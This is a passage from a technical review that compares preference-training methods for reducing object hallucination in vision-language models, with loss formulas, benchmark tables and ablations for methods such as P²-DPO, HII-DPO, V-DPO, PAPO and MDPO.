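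$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VD}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m, y_{\text{orig}}) - \hat r(m, y_{\text{small}})\big)$$

The loss doesn't include the small copy of the image, so the partition function cancels and the model can't lower the loss by recognising a damaged image. But it can again lower the loss by using text cues such as length. Answers to the small images tended to be longer, and the model's answers became shorter after training. Shorter answers alone would have reduced the loss, but accuracy also rose, so the model learned more than brevity.

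Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B and tested them on questions about tables, photographs and mathematics. In one version, they kept only pairs with a correct answer from the original image and a wrong answer from the small copy. After training on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, the 7B model's accuracy on GQA rose from 40.0 to 47.5 percent. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers raised accuracy only to 43.1 percent.

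Much of the benefit probably comes from the information about which answers are correct. In a control experiment, Huang and colleagues took both the right and the wrong answer from the original image. On WikiTQ, a test about tables, the 3B model then gained 10.4 to 12.2 points, depending on the training set. When the wrong answers came from small copies of the image instead, it gained 12.2 to 14.0 points, which was less than two points more for each training set.

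Without the correctness filter, the method works only if the image copies are severely degraded. After training on VQA, another set of questions about photographs, the 7B model scored 44.6 percent on GQA when the copies had a tenth of the original width and height. When they had four fifths, it scored 36.4 percent, which is lower than the untrained model. When the image is only slightly shrunk, the two answers are probably about equally good, so the preference between them is close to random. Huang and colleagues did not test object hallucination or compare their method with an image-comparison loss.

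### P²-DPO

In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) combine this approach with a comparison between images. They build two kinds of pair from each image and question:

- **Focus pairs.** A program uses the model's attention to find the most relevant region of the image. The model writes the preferred response with the original and a separate crop of that region, and the rejected response with a copy that has the region partly erased. The loss compares both responses under the original image.
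- **Robustness pairs.** The model writes the preferred response with the original and the rejected response with a noisy copy. The loss compares both responses under the noisy copy, which trains the model to describe the scene correctly despite the noise.

A third loss, which Zhang and colleagues call the calibration loss, compares images. Let $m_+$ be the original together with the crop, and $m_-$ the copy with the region partly erased. The loss is

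$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{calib}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_+, x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_-, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid m_+, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid m_-, x)}\right)$$

The first part is the good answer's image-level margin. The loss subtracts the reference model's margin for the rejected answer from it, whereas an ordinary image-comparison loss would subtract the reference model's margin for the good answer. Because the reference model is frozen, this substitution changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction.

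Zhang and colleagues also argue that a model learns more from its own responses than from those of people or other models. They reason that if the reference model gives a preferred response almost no probability, the response's implicit reward becomes enormous and the gradient vanishes. This doesn't hold at the start of training, when the trained model is identical to the reference model, so every response has an implicit reward of zero and every pair has the same weight in the gradient. Self-generated responses may still be easier to learn from, but this argument doesn't show that they are.

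The training used about 5,000 images and questions from RLHF-V, without the human preferences. AMBER Hal fell from 36.4 to 26.7 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 29.0 to 24.9 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 39.1 to 38.2 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The paper doesn't report AMBER's Cover score.

The ablation on LLaVA-1.5-7B offers the nearest thing to a test of the image comparison:

| Version | AMBER Hal (%) | POPE F1 | MMHal-Bench score (0–6) |
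|---|---|---|---|
| P²-DPO | 29.3 | 87.4 | 2.43 |
| without the calibration loss | 33.1 | 86.2 | 2.33 |
| without robustness pairs | 33.6 | 85.3 | 2.26 |
| without focus pairs | 34.7 | 85.8 | 2.30 |

Removing the calibration loss raises AMBER Hal by 3.8 points, or almost two standard errors, so the image comparison seems to help beyond the response comparisons. However, the full method scores 29.3 percent in this ablation and 26.7 percent in the main results. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this difference, which is more than half the size of the 3.8-point increase.

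### Hiding an object but keeping the scene

Yang and colleagues' HII-DPO uses images altered to induce hallucinations. For example, a program covers the sink in a photograph of a kitchen but leaves the counter, taps and cupboards visible. Because of its language prior, the model is likely to mention a sink even though the image no longer shows one.

The procedure has three steps:

1. An object detector finds objects from COCO's 80 categories, and a program masks one of them. It repeats the detection and masking until the detector no longer finds the object.
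2. The model that will be trained describes the masked image ten times. The program keeps the image only if at least five descriptions mention the hidden object.
3. The model writes further descriptions of the masked image, sentence by sentence. The program looks for places where the same opening text leads to both an accurate sentence and one containing an object that the detector can't find. These become the preferred and rejected responses.

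If $m_{-o}$ is the image with object $o$ hidden, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HII}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m_{-o}, y_w) - \hat r(m_{-o}, y_l)\big)$$

HII-DPO conditions both responses on the altered image, and the original never appears, so the method is ordinary DPO on unusual images. The table below lists it with the other methods that compare responses.

| Pairs | Image for writing the preferred response | Image for writing the rejected response | Image in the loss |
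|---|---|---|---|
| VisualDeltas | original | small copy | original |
| P²-DPO, focus | original and crop | region partly erased | original |
| P²-DPO, robustness | original | noisy copy | noisy copy |
| HII-DPO | object hidden | object hidden | object hidden |

An image-comparison loss would make "There is a sink under the window" more likely for the original kitchen image and less likely for the masked copy. HII-DPO only trains the model to make it less likely for the masked copy. A model could therefore lower the HII-DPO loss by mentioning sinks less often in every kitchen, including those that have one.

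Yang and colleagues made their training pairs from 8,000 Visual Genome photographs. They also built a test, the Masked-Object-Hallucination benchmark, from about 800 masked COCO images on which several models all mentioned the hidden object. It has a yes/no question about the hidden object and a request for a detailed description. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, all hallucination rates in percent, include SENTINEL, an earlier method that also trains on pairs of single sentences:

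| Training | Object HalBench, responses | AMBER Hal | Hidden object, yes/no | Hidden object, descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 52.7 | 35.5 | 52.2 | 68.6 |
| MDPO | 30.7 | 27.5 | 50.7 | 53.2 |
| SENTINEL | 5.5 | 14.6 | 38.3 | 38.8 |
| HII-DPO | 4.0 | 13.5 | 28.1 | 18.8 |
| SENTINEL and image comparison | 1.5 | 6.7 | 13.5 | 8.6 |

HII-DPO does far better than MDPO, but the masked images can't account for most of that advantage, because SENTINEL does nearly as well without them on the two standard benchmarks. On Object HalBench, HII-DPO and SENTINEL differ by only four or five responses if the test used the usual 300. HII-DPO clearly beats SENTINEL on hidden objects, but there the test images resemble the ones HII-DPO was trained on.

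With the 13B model, MDPO nearly matched HII-DPO on the yes/no questions about hidden objects, scoring 45.6 percent to HII-DPO's 43.8 percent (lower is better). HII-DPO did much better on descriptions, scoring 17.5 percent to MDPO's 48.3 percent.

The last row of the table shows the results of using the masked images in an image-comparison loss. Yang and colleagues added these comparisons to SENTINEL's training data, which more than halved AMBER Hal, a much larger change than chance would explain. The resulting model also had lower rates than HII-DPO on all four measures, although it was trained on SENTINEL's pairs as well.

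But accuracy fell compared with SENTINEL alone, from 78.4 to 77.0 percent on the general question test VQAv2 and from 69.2 to 67.9 percent on ScienceQA. Yang and colleagues suggest that the loss makes models more cautious and briefer, because it lowers the probability of a whole description even when most of it is still true of the masked image. They don't report Cover for any of these models, so part of the fall in hallucination may come from naming fewer objects.

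### Visual contrastive decoding

An altered image can also correct the model's predictions while it writes, without any training. Visual contrastive decoding, which Leng and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this by computing two predictions for every token, one with the original image and one with a distorted copy. It then subtracts part of the second from the first. Zhang and colleagues use a version with a noisy copy $m'$ to write the preferred responses in their robustness pairs:

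$$p(y_t) = \text{softmax}\big((1+\lambda)\, h(y_t \mid m, x, y_{<t}) - \lambda\, h(y_t \mid m', x, y_{<t})\big)$$

$h$ is the model's raw score for a token before the softmax turns scores into probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the subtraction. The resulting probability is proportional to $p(y_t \mid m)^{1+\lambda} / p(y_t \mid m')^{\lambda}$, with the prompt and earlier tokens omitted from the notation.

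Suppose the model is about to name an object on the dining table. "Fork" has a probability of 0.30 with the original image and 0.28 with the noisy copy, while "bowl" has 0.20 and 0.05. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores become $0.30^2/0.28 \approx 0.32$ for "fork" and $0.20^2/0.05 = 0.80$ for "bowl". "Bowl" now scores higher than "fork" because its probability depended much more on the picture.

The subtraction can also give implausible words high scores. A word with a probability of 0.001 under the original image and 0.000001 under the noisy copy would get a score of 1, higher than "bowl". The method therefore only considers tokens already plausible with the original image.

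Visual contrastive decoding takes roughly twice the computation of ordinary decoding because it predicts every token under both images. It needs this extra computation for every answer, whereas a trained model needs it only during training. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, visual contrastive decoding lowered the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 62 to 58 percent, a difference of about four questions. It also slightly lowered the average POPE F1, from 85.1 to 84.5. P²-DPO reached a hallucination rate of 56 percent and an average F1 of 87.4.

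### V-DPO

Xie and colleagues brought a similar contrast into training. To DPO's trade-off between reward and drift, V-DPO adds a bonus for making predictions that differ from those the model would make without the image:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(m,x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid m,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid m,x)\big] + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid m,x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

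The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. In practice, Xie and colleagues replace the visual input with zeros to get the prediction without an image. Solving for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives a loss with an additional term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{V-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(f(m, y_w) - f(m, y_l)\big)$$

$$f(m, y) = \hat r(m, y) - \alpha\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid m, x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid \mathbf{0}, x)\big]$$

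Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward from DPO, and the bracket measures how much the image adds to the response's log-probability. No gradient flows through the bracket, because Xie and colleagues wanted to keep the model's predictions without an image stable. For a single pair, the V-DPO gradient therefore has the same direction as the DPO gradient and differs only in size.

In the earlier example, the log-ratios of the two table descriptions differed by 5, so with $\beta = 0.1$, DPO multiplies the gradient by $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$. If $\alpha = \beta$ and the photograph contributes 8 to the log-probability gap between the descriptions, V-DPO's factor is $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.57$. If the photograph contributes nothing, the factor is again 0.38. V-DPO thus gives more weight to pairs where the image helps identify the better description than to pairs where the text alone is enough.

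Xie and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on two datasets of 5,000 pairs each, RLHF-V and a synthetic set that contained both response pairs and image pairs. For the image pairs, a language model proposed an unexpected replacement for an object in a photograph, and an image generator painted it in. On an image pair, the DPO baseline is exactly the image-comparison loss, so the synthetic data allow a direct comparison.

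| Training data | Loss | AMBER Hal (%) | AMBER Cover (%) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 36.4 | 51.0 | 62 |
| synthetic, both kinds of pair | DPO | 33.6 | 50.2 | 59 |
| | V-DPO | 30.8 | 49.1 | 53 |
| RLHF-V, response pairs only | DPO | 27.3 | 49.7 | 60 |
| | V-DPO | 27.3 | 49.7 | 56 |

With the synthetic data, V-DPO lowers AMBER Hal by 2.8 points compared with DPO, a little over one standard error, and lowers Cover by about one point. With RLHF-V, V-DPO and DPO have identical rates on AMBER. V-DPO does better on MMHal-Bench with both datasets, but only by four to six questions. The choice of data mattered more on AMBER than the choice of loss.

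How much P²-DPO improves on DPO depends on which DPO result it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues list an AMBER Hal of 34.5 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B after DPO on RLHF-V, while Xie and colleagues measured 27.3 percent. P²-DPO's 26.7 percent is a large improvement on the first figure but only 0.6 points below the second.

V-DPO improved slightly when a frozen copy of the original model made the predictions without an image. AMBER's CHAIR score fell from 6.6 to 6.3 percent with the synthetic data and from 5.6 to 5.2 percent with RLHF-V. Without the frozen copy, training also changes these predictions, which makes them a less reliable baseline for what the image adds.

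### Perception-aware policy optimization

In experiments with grey canvases, Ye and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can raise a model's scores on geometry problems without teaching it anything about diagrams. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for relying on the image.

Their method, PAPO, builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, GRPO samples several responses, gives a reward of 1 to those with the correct final answer, and makes responses that score above the group's average more likely. PAPO also computes the probability of the same responses under a copy $m'$ with 60 percent of its small square patches blacked out at random. The objective is

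$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + w\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m,x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m',x)\big] - \eta_1 H\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m,x)\big] - \eta_2 H\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m',x)\big]$$

The Kullback-Leibler term is the image-level margin from the image-comparison loss, averaged over the model's own responses. $H$ is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible words.

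The bonus doesn't depend on whether a response is true, so a false response can still earn a large bonus. Only the reward for a correct final answer favors true responses. The bonus also has no upper limit, whereas the sigmoid in the image-comparison loss shrinks the gradient as the margin grows. A model can therefore keep increasing its bonus long after doing so stops being useful.

A model can widen the gap in log probability between the original and masked images by writing strange words. If "bowl" has a probability of 0.9 under the original and 0.1 under the masked copy, it adds 2.2 to the gap. A stray word with probabilities of one in ten thousand and one in ten million adds 6.9. When Wang and colleagues trained a 7B model with $w = 0.02$ and no entropy terms, the model began to insert unrelated words and numbers into its reasoning. The gap also varied 8.4 times as much from token to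 token as in a model trained with GRPO alone.

The entropy terms discourage this by keeping the model's predictions concentrated on a few likely words, so it seldom produces a stray one. Wang and colleagues compared several remedies for the collapsing 7B model:

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 58.8 |
| PAPO with a stronger penalty for leaving the reference model | 60.4 |
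| PAPO with an entropy penalty under the original image | 61.1 |
| PAPO with entropy penalties under both images | 61.7 |

An entropy penalty applied only under the masked image delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The bonus also has to stay small. With $w = 0.04$, the 3B model's average accuracy fell to 34.4 percent despite the entropy penalties, compared with 47.9 percent for GRPO.

Completely black images brought on the collapse sooner and helped less than partly masked ones. The 3B model averaged 49.3 percent with 60 percent of the patches masked and 48.5 percent with all of them masked. Wang and colleagues suggest that a black image teaches the model to attend to pictures regardless of what they contain.

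The averages cover nine scores from tests of mathematics, logic, counting and general knowledge. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 60 percent of the total gain came from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9 to 89.8 percent. Most of the other scores rose only slightly, and one fell.

Wang and colleagues also examined 60 problems that the GRPO model got wrong by misreading the image. PAPO solved 41 percent of them, misread the image in 24 percent, and made a different kind of error in 25 percent. This suggests some improvement in perception, though the sample includes only problems that GRPO failed. Wang and colleagues did not test object hallucination or an image-comparison loss. PAPO's additional predictions and updates made each training step 19 percent longer for the 3B model and 42 percent longer for the 7B model.

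## When the image comparison reduces hallucination and when it does not

In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, MDPO did better than DPO, but later groups that compared the two methods using the same data and base model got mixed results. The clearest pattern is that adding an image comparison helps most when the response comparison alone leaves a lot of hallucination. Some of the gains credited to the image comparison may come from the anchor term, because MDPO adds both to DPO at once.

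### Yes/no questions and free descriptions

Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 with DPO and MDPO on their 21,400 image-prompt pairs. All scores are percentages, and lower is better in the first three score columns and higher in the last two.

| Model | Training | Object HalBench, responses | Object HalBench, mentions | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER yes/no accuracy | HallusionBench aAcc |
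|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 56.5 | 27.9 | 56.2 | 71.8 | 41.7 |
| | DPO | 12.9 | 8.8 | 49.0 | 71.3 | 40.2 |
| | MDPO | 19.9 | 10.1 | 50.0 | 80.6 | 42.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | none | 51.2 | 25.1 | 59.4 | 71.3 | 43.5 |
| | DPO | 15.4 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 69.2 | 39.5 |
| | MDPO | 20.9 | 10.8 | 43.8 | 83.8 | 39.9 |

MDPO did much better than DPO on AMBER's yes/no questions but worse on Object HalBench. The Object HalBench gaps for the two models are 7.0 and 5.5 points, or about 2.3 and 1.8 standard errors. MDPO did worse with both models, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although the two results are not fully independent because both models described the same images. The two methods scored nearly the same on MMHal-Bench, where the gaps amount to one and two questions.

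Liu and colleagues suggest that their training data caused the poor result on Object HalBench. They argue that the machine-written captions behind their preference pairs mostly cover objects and the general scene, with little fine visual detail, which makes the pairs noisy. They expect this noise to do more harm in long descriptions than in answers to simple questions.

They did not test this explanation, for example by training on better captions, and it has two weaknesses. Object HalBench counts objects, which the captions are supposed to cover well. DPO also learned from the same noisy pairs and did better, so noise alone doesn't explain why MDPO fell behind. MDPO may have fallen behind because it initially pushes up the probability of the good answer three times as strongly as DPO does. If that answer repeats a mistake from the caption, MDPO reinforces the mistake more. Training with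 both methods on answers that people had checked would test this.

The AMBER result is also harder to interpret than it looks. DPO left the 7B model's accuracy almost unchanged but raised its F1 from 74.5 to 82.6. If every response is a clear yes or no, these two scores determine how many answers of each kind were right. Let $N$ be the share of all questions that the model correctly answers with "no". Then

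$$F_1 = \frac{2N}{2N + 1 - \text{accuracy}}$$

Solving for $N$, and subtracting it from the accuracy to get the correct "yes" answers, gives these approximate shares for the 7B model:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | F1 | Correct "no" (% of all questions) | Correct "yes" (% of all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 71.8 | 74.5 | 41 | 31 |
| DPO | 71.3 | 82.6 | 68 | 3 |
| MDPO | 80.6 | 86.3 | 61 | 19 |
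| SymMPO | 82.6 | 87.7 | 62 | 21 |
| SymMPO without the pair loss | 81.7 | 87.1 | 62 | 20 |
| SymMPO without the anchor | 79.5 | 87.4 | 71 | 8 |

After DPO, the model apparently almost stopped giving correct "yes" answers. The drop was smaller after MDPO, which accounts for its higher accuracy. SymMPO shows much of the same drop when trained without its anchor, but not when trained without its pair loss. The anchor may therefore explain much of MDPO's lead over DPO on these questions.

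These shares are only a rough guide. For the 13B model after DPO, Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of 69.2 percent and an F1 of 84.6, but F1 can't exceed 81.8 at that accuracy if every response is counted as yes or no. The scoring program may have counted some responses as neither, or averaged F1 differently.

### How much hallucination DPO leaves behind

The difference between descriptions and yes/no questions can't be the whole explanation, because MDPO has also outperformed DPO on Object HalBench. The table below lists the experiments comparing DPO with and without an image comparison on the same data, ordered by DPO's response-level hallucination rate. Rates are comparable only within a row. Some methods also add an anchor.

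| Experiment | Model | Preference data | DPO (%) | With image comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, MDPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Silkie | 49.0 | 35.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, MDPO | Bunny-v1.0-3B | Silkie | 44.3 | 27.0 |
| Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Silkie | 42.3 | 30.7 |
| Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Silkie | 38.3 | 33.3 |
| Kim and Yoon | LLaVA-1.5-13B | VTC | 36.0 | 30.3 |
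| Kim and Yoon | LLaVA-1.5-7B | VTC | 28.3 | 26.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | their own | 15.4 | 20.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | their own | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| Fu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6-7B | RLHF-V | 11.0 | 9.8 |
| Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | Idefics2-8B | Silkie | 6.0 | 7.3 |

The image comparison reduces hallucination substantially where more than 40 percent of responses contain a hallucination after DPO, but little or not at all where fewer than 16 percent do. Part of this pattern is expected, since a low rate has less room to fall. A DPO run with a high rate by chance also moves an experiment up the table and makes the image comparison look better. But neither effect explains why hallucination rose in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

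The preference data probably matter because they determine how much the model can learn from comparing two responses. If the responses differ mostly in style, comparing them provides little information about the image, and the image comparison can supply some of what is missing. If they differ in visible facts, DPO already trains the model to choose the answer that fits the image.

Wu and colleagues tested ordinary VLFeedback pairs and their own MVC pairs with the same two base models. The average improvement covers nine measures, but only the two from MMHal-Bench concern hallucination.

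| Model | Data | Average improvement, DPO | Average improvement, MDPO | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate, DPO | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate, MDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLFeedback | +0.82% | +2.34% | 65% | 57% |
| | MVC | +7.54% | +1.43% | 53% | 56% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B | VLFeedback | −0.11% | +1.88% | 48% | 42% |
| | MVC | +4.70% | +4.67% | 38% | 38% |

MDPO outperformed DPO in both models on VLFeedback, but on MVC it did worse in one and tied in the other. One would expect this if the image comparison compensates for uninformative response pairs. The hallucination rates follow the same pattern, but even the largest gap, eight points, is little more than one standard error.

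The averages for LLaVA-1.5 also depend heavily on individual benchmarks. MDPO's lead on VLFeedback comes entirely from the two MMHal-Bench measures. DPO does better overall on the other seven, largely because MDPO lowered accuracy on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, to 41.7 percent, compared with 49.2 percent for DPO. On MVC, more than a third of DPO's lead comes from RealWorldQA, where it scored 42.1 percent and MDPO scored 35.2. MMHal-Bench contributes less than a quarter, so the 6.1-point difference in average improvement mostly reflects general visual ability.

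Deng and colleagues found something similar on HallusionBench. The answers in their edited pairs differ by only a few words, while those in their synthetic pairs differ more. With synthetic pairs, MDPO's overall accuracy was higher than DPO's by 2.8 points for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B and 5.3 points for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. With edited pairs, the differences were −0.2 and +0.6 points. Only the 5.3-point gap is larger than two standard errors. The average over their five benchmarks is less clear, because switching from synthetic to edited pairs shrank MDPO's lead from 0.73 to 0.16 points for LLaVA-OneVision but increased it from 1.32 to 1.62 points for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave.

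The image comparison can still reduce hallucination when the response pairs are already informative. The answers in Kim and Yoon's VTC data differ in visible details, yet adding crops to DPO lowered AMBER Hal by about four points in both LLaVA-1.5 models, about two standard errors in each case.

### Objects, attributes and relations

AMBER scores existence, attribute and relation questions separately, so we can check whether the image comparison helps with some kinds of error and not others. In the next table, each result gives the accuracy on existence questions and then on relation questions, in percent. "NeXT" is LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B and "OneVision" is LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The middle columns show which parts each loss has in its original form.

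| Method | Image comparison? | Anchor? | NeXT, synthetic pairs | NeXT, edited pairs | OneVision, synthetic pairs | OneVision, edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | | | 89.03 / 74.51 | 89.03 / 74.51 | 91.67 / 75.98 | 91.67 / 75.98 |
| DPO | no | no | 86.11 / 78.71 | 92.47 / 76.20 | 92.37 / 82.85 | 94.24 / 80.99 |
| V-DPO | only to weight pairs | no | 86.21 / 78.47 | 91.98 / 76.50 | 92.02 / 83.69 | 94.65 / 81.56 |
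| S-VCO | yes | no | 86.17 / 79.21 | 91.41 / 79.15 | 92.94 / 81.71 | 95.36 / 79.10 |
| SymMPO | no | yes | 88.63 / 76.54 | 92.89 / 74.52 | 95.82 / 75.46 | 96.24 / 76.03 |
| MDPO | yes | yes | 88.36 / 77.16 | 92.55 / 74.64 | 95.68 / 74.80 | 96.28 / 76.39 |

MDPO beat DPO on existence questions in all four settings, though by only 0.08 points for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave with edited pairs. It did worse on relation questions in every setting, by 1.6 points in both LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave settings and by 8.1 and 4.6 points for LLaVA-OneVision. The 8.1-point gap arose mainly because DPO improved relation accuracy by almost seven points over the untrained model, while MDPO reduced it by about one. On attribute questions, MDPO was 3.4 and 2.2 points ahead for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, but 0.9 points behind and 0.1 ahead for LLaVA-OneVision.

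The anchor seems to explain the trade-off between existence and relations better than the image comparison does. In every setting, both methods with an anchor did better on existence and worse on relations than all three methods without one. SymMPO has an anchor but compares responses, and its scores are close to MDPO's. The scores of S-VCO, which compares images without an anchor, are mostly closer to DPO's.

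Deng and colleagues' ablation of their method, IC-VCO, supports this. When they removed the anchor, existence accuracy fell from 92.7 to 90.9 percent and relation accuracy rose from 70.5 to 73.6 percent.

A change in how readily the model answers "no" could produce part of this pattern, since "no" is the correct answer to every existence question. CRPE, a separate test of objects and relations, avoids this problem by using multiple choice. There, MDPO beat DPO at recognising objects by 2.2 and 2.9 points for LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, which suggests a real improvement. For LLaVA-OneVision it led by only 0.1 and 0.7 points, although DPO already scored about 95 percent. On CRPE's relation questions, MDPO scored between 0.5 points lower and 2.1 points higher than DPO, so the large loss on AMBER's relation questions may not mean that the model understands relations less well.

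The anchor's role is still puzzling. It seemed to prevent a drift towards "no" in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but in Deng and colleagues' experiment the methods with an anchor do best where "no" is always right. The two experiments also had different starting points, since Deng and colleagues first fine-tuned every model on the good answers.

Neither group reports repeated runs or error bars. The standard errors given here reflect only the limited number of test questions, not the variation between training runs. Deng and colleagues' ablations give a rough idea of that variation. Removing any one of several minor parts of IC-VCO left its relation accuracy between 69.9 and 72.6 percent. Variation between runs could easily produce the gaps of one or two points between DPO and MDPO, but probably not a gap of eight points.

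### Responses the model could have written itself

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that the most important condition is that the preferred response is on-policy, meaning that the reference model gives it more than a negligible probability. If GPT-4V or a person writes the preferred response, the model being trained might almost never produce it. Making such a response likely would move the model very far from the reference model, which DPO penalises. They conclude that a model can't learn strictly off-policy responses through DPO.

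Training on preference pairs can in principle make any answer more likely, because a language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, but long answers that the model rarely writes are difficult to teach this way. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair's weight in the gradient falls to 0.01 once the gap between the two log-ratios reaches 46. Suppose the whole gap comes from making a 100-token preferred answer more likely, and that its tokens started with an average probability of 10 percent. That average would rise only to about 16 percent before the pair had almost no influence, so the model would still be very unlikely to write the answer.

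Their method, OPA-DPO, makes the good responses more likely before preference training starts:

1. The model describes images from 4,800 samples of an existing preference dataset.
2. GPT-4V corrects the errors in these descriptions with as few changes as possible.
3. The model learns from the corrected responses, and from the dataset's own good responses, through ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model becomes the new reference model.
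4. Preference training combines response comparisons, an image comparison with a weight of 0.2, and an anchor. The altered images have 30 percent of their pixels masked.

These are the hallucination rates for LLaVA-1.5, in percent:

| Version | 7B: AMBER Hal | 7B: Object HalBench, responses | 13B: AMBER Hal | 13B: Object HalBench, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 34.7 | 55.7 | 31.8 | 51.0 |
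| fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 31.3 |
| preference training only | 22.6 | 23.0 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| OPA-DPO (both) | 11.6 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 16.3 |
| OPA-DPO without the image comparison | 15.4 | 14.7 | 16.9 | 21.3 |
| OPA-DPO without the anchor | 13.2 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 17.3 |

Skipping the fine-tuning raised AMBER Hal by 11.0 points for the 7B model and 14.7 for the 13B. Removing the image comparison raised it by 3.8 and 4.1 points, about two and a half standard errors each. The fine-tuning therefore mattered more than the image comparison, although the comparison had a low weight. The comparison also mattered more than the anchor here, so the anchor doesn't explain every gain from methods like MDPO.

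The fine-tuning may help simply because it teaches the model good answers. For the 7B model, fine-tuning alone lowered AMBER Hal by 11.5 points and preference training alone lowered it by 12.1. Together they lowered it by 23.1, almost the sum of the two. There is no sign here that fine-tuning made the preference training more effective, though the on-policy argument predicts that it would. The 13B model fits the argument better, because the combined reduction was 19.0 points, more than the 14.7 that the separate reductions add up to.

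In OPA-DPO, the image comparison helps partly by preventing repetition, which has little to do with how well the model uses the image. Without the comparison, 15.7 percent of the 7B model's AMBER responses and 17.1 percent of the 13B's got stuck repeating a sentence or phrase, but less than one percent did when it was included. Repetition can inflate the mention-level hallucination rate. On Object HalBench, removing the comparison raised the 7B model's mention-level rate from 4.3 to 9.9 percent, but only about five more responses contained a hallucination.

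A model can also learn from corrected responses through ordinary DPO without this preparation. In *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4V correct LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 5,000 randomly chosen images, then applied DPO with no image comparison in the loss. On AMBER, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell from 7.6 to 2.6 percent, close to OPA-DPO's 2.2. In a separate captioning test, the share of responses with a hallucinated object fell from 47.3 to 6.1 percent.

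Xu and colleagues also used altered images to choose the training data. They added noise to each photograph and kept those where the noise most reduced the model's confidence and the match between image and description. Training on these photographs lowered the hallucination rate in captioning only slightly further, to 5.6 percent. DPO also worked on random images, which suggests that being on-policy is a matter of degree, since most of the words are still the model's own even when GPT-4V writes the correction.

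Deng and colleagues' results show that fine-tuning beforehand doesn't make the other losses redundant. They fine-tuned all their models first, and MDPO still had a higher average than DPO in all four settings, though never by more than 1.62 points.

### Newer base models

Most of these comparisons use models released in 2023 or 2024. For models from 2025, the closest matched evidence comes from Li and colleagues' MISP-DPO. On MMHal-Bench, MISP-DPO beat DPO by five questions for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and tied with DPO for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where DPO had left fewer errors. This fits the idea that the image comparison helps less when DPO leaves few errors, but two results on 96 questions are weak support.

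Newer models don't always hallucinate less in long descriptions. In *DA-DPO* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a response-level hallucination rate of 30.7 percent on Object HalBench before preference training. Training on 50,000 samples with a version of DPO that weights preference pairs by difficulty lowered this only to 25.0 percent. It also lowered the model's POPE score from 88.6 to 80.6 and its accuracy on GQA, the general question test, from 62.5 to 56.4 percent. There is still room for an image comparison to reduce hallucination here, provided it doesn't lower these two scores further.

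Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model with P²-DPO, which includes an image comparison. Training lowered the base model's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench by 3.1 percentage points, which is three questions. Accuracy on AMBER's relation questions rose from 77.9 to 80.9 percent, so training with an image comparison doesn't always harm performance on relations. Both results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the image comparison contributed.

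The conclusion about a newer model can also depend on which hallucination rate is used. Ko and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B with two variants of DPO, SimPO and RDPO, neither of which compares images. The resulting models had similar response-level hallucination rates on Object HalBench, 3.9 and 3.4 percent. On AMBER, 2.9 percent of the objects each model mentioned were absent from the image, but 17.8 percent of the SimPO model's responses contained such an object, compared with 38.7 percent of the RDPO model's. This is probably because the RDPO model mentioned more objects per response, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

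## Whether the models see better or name fewer objects

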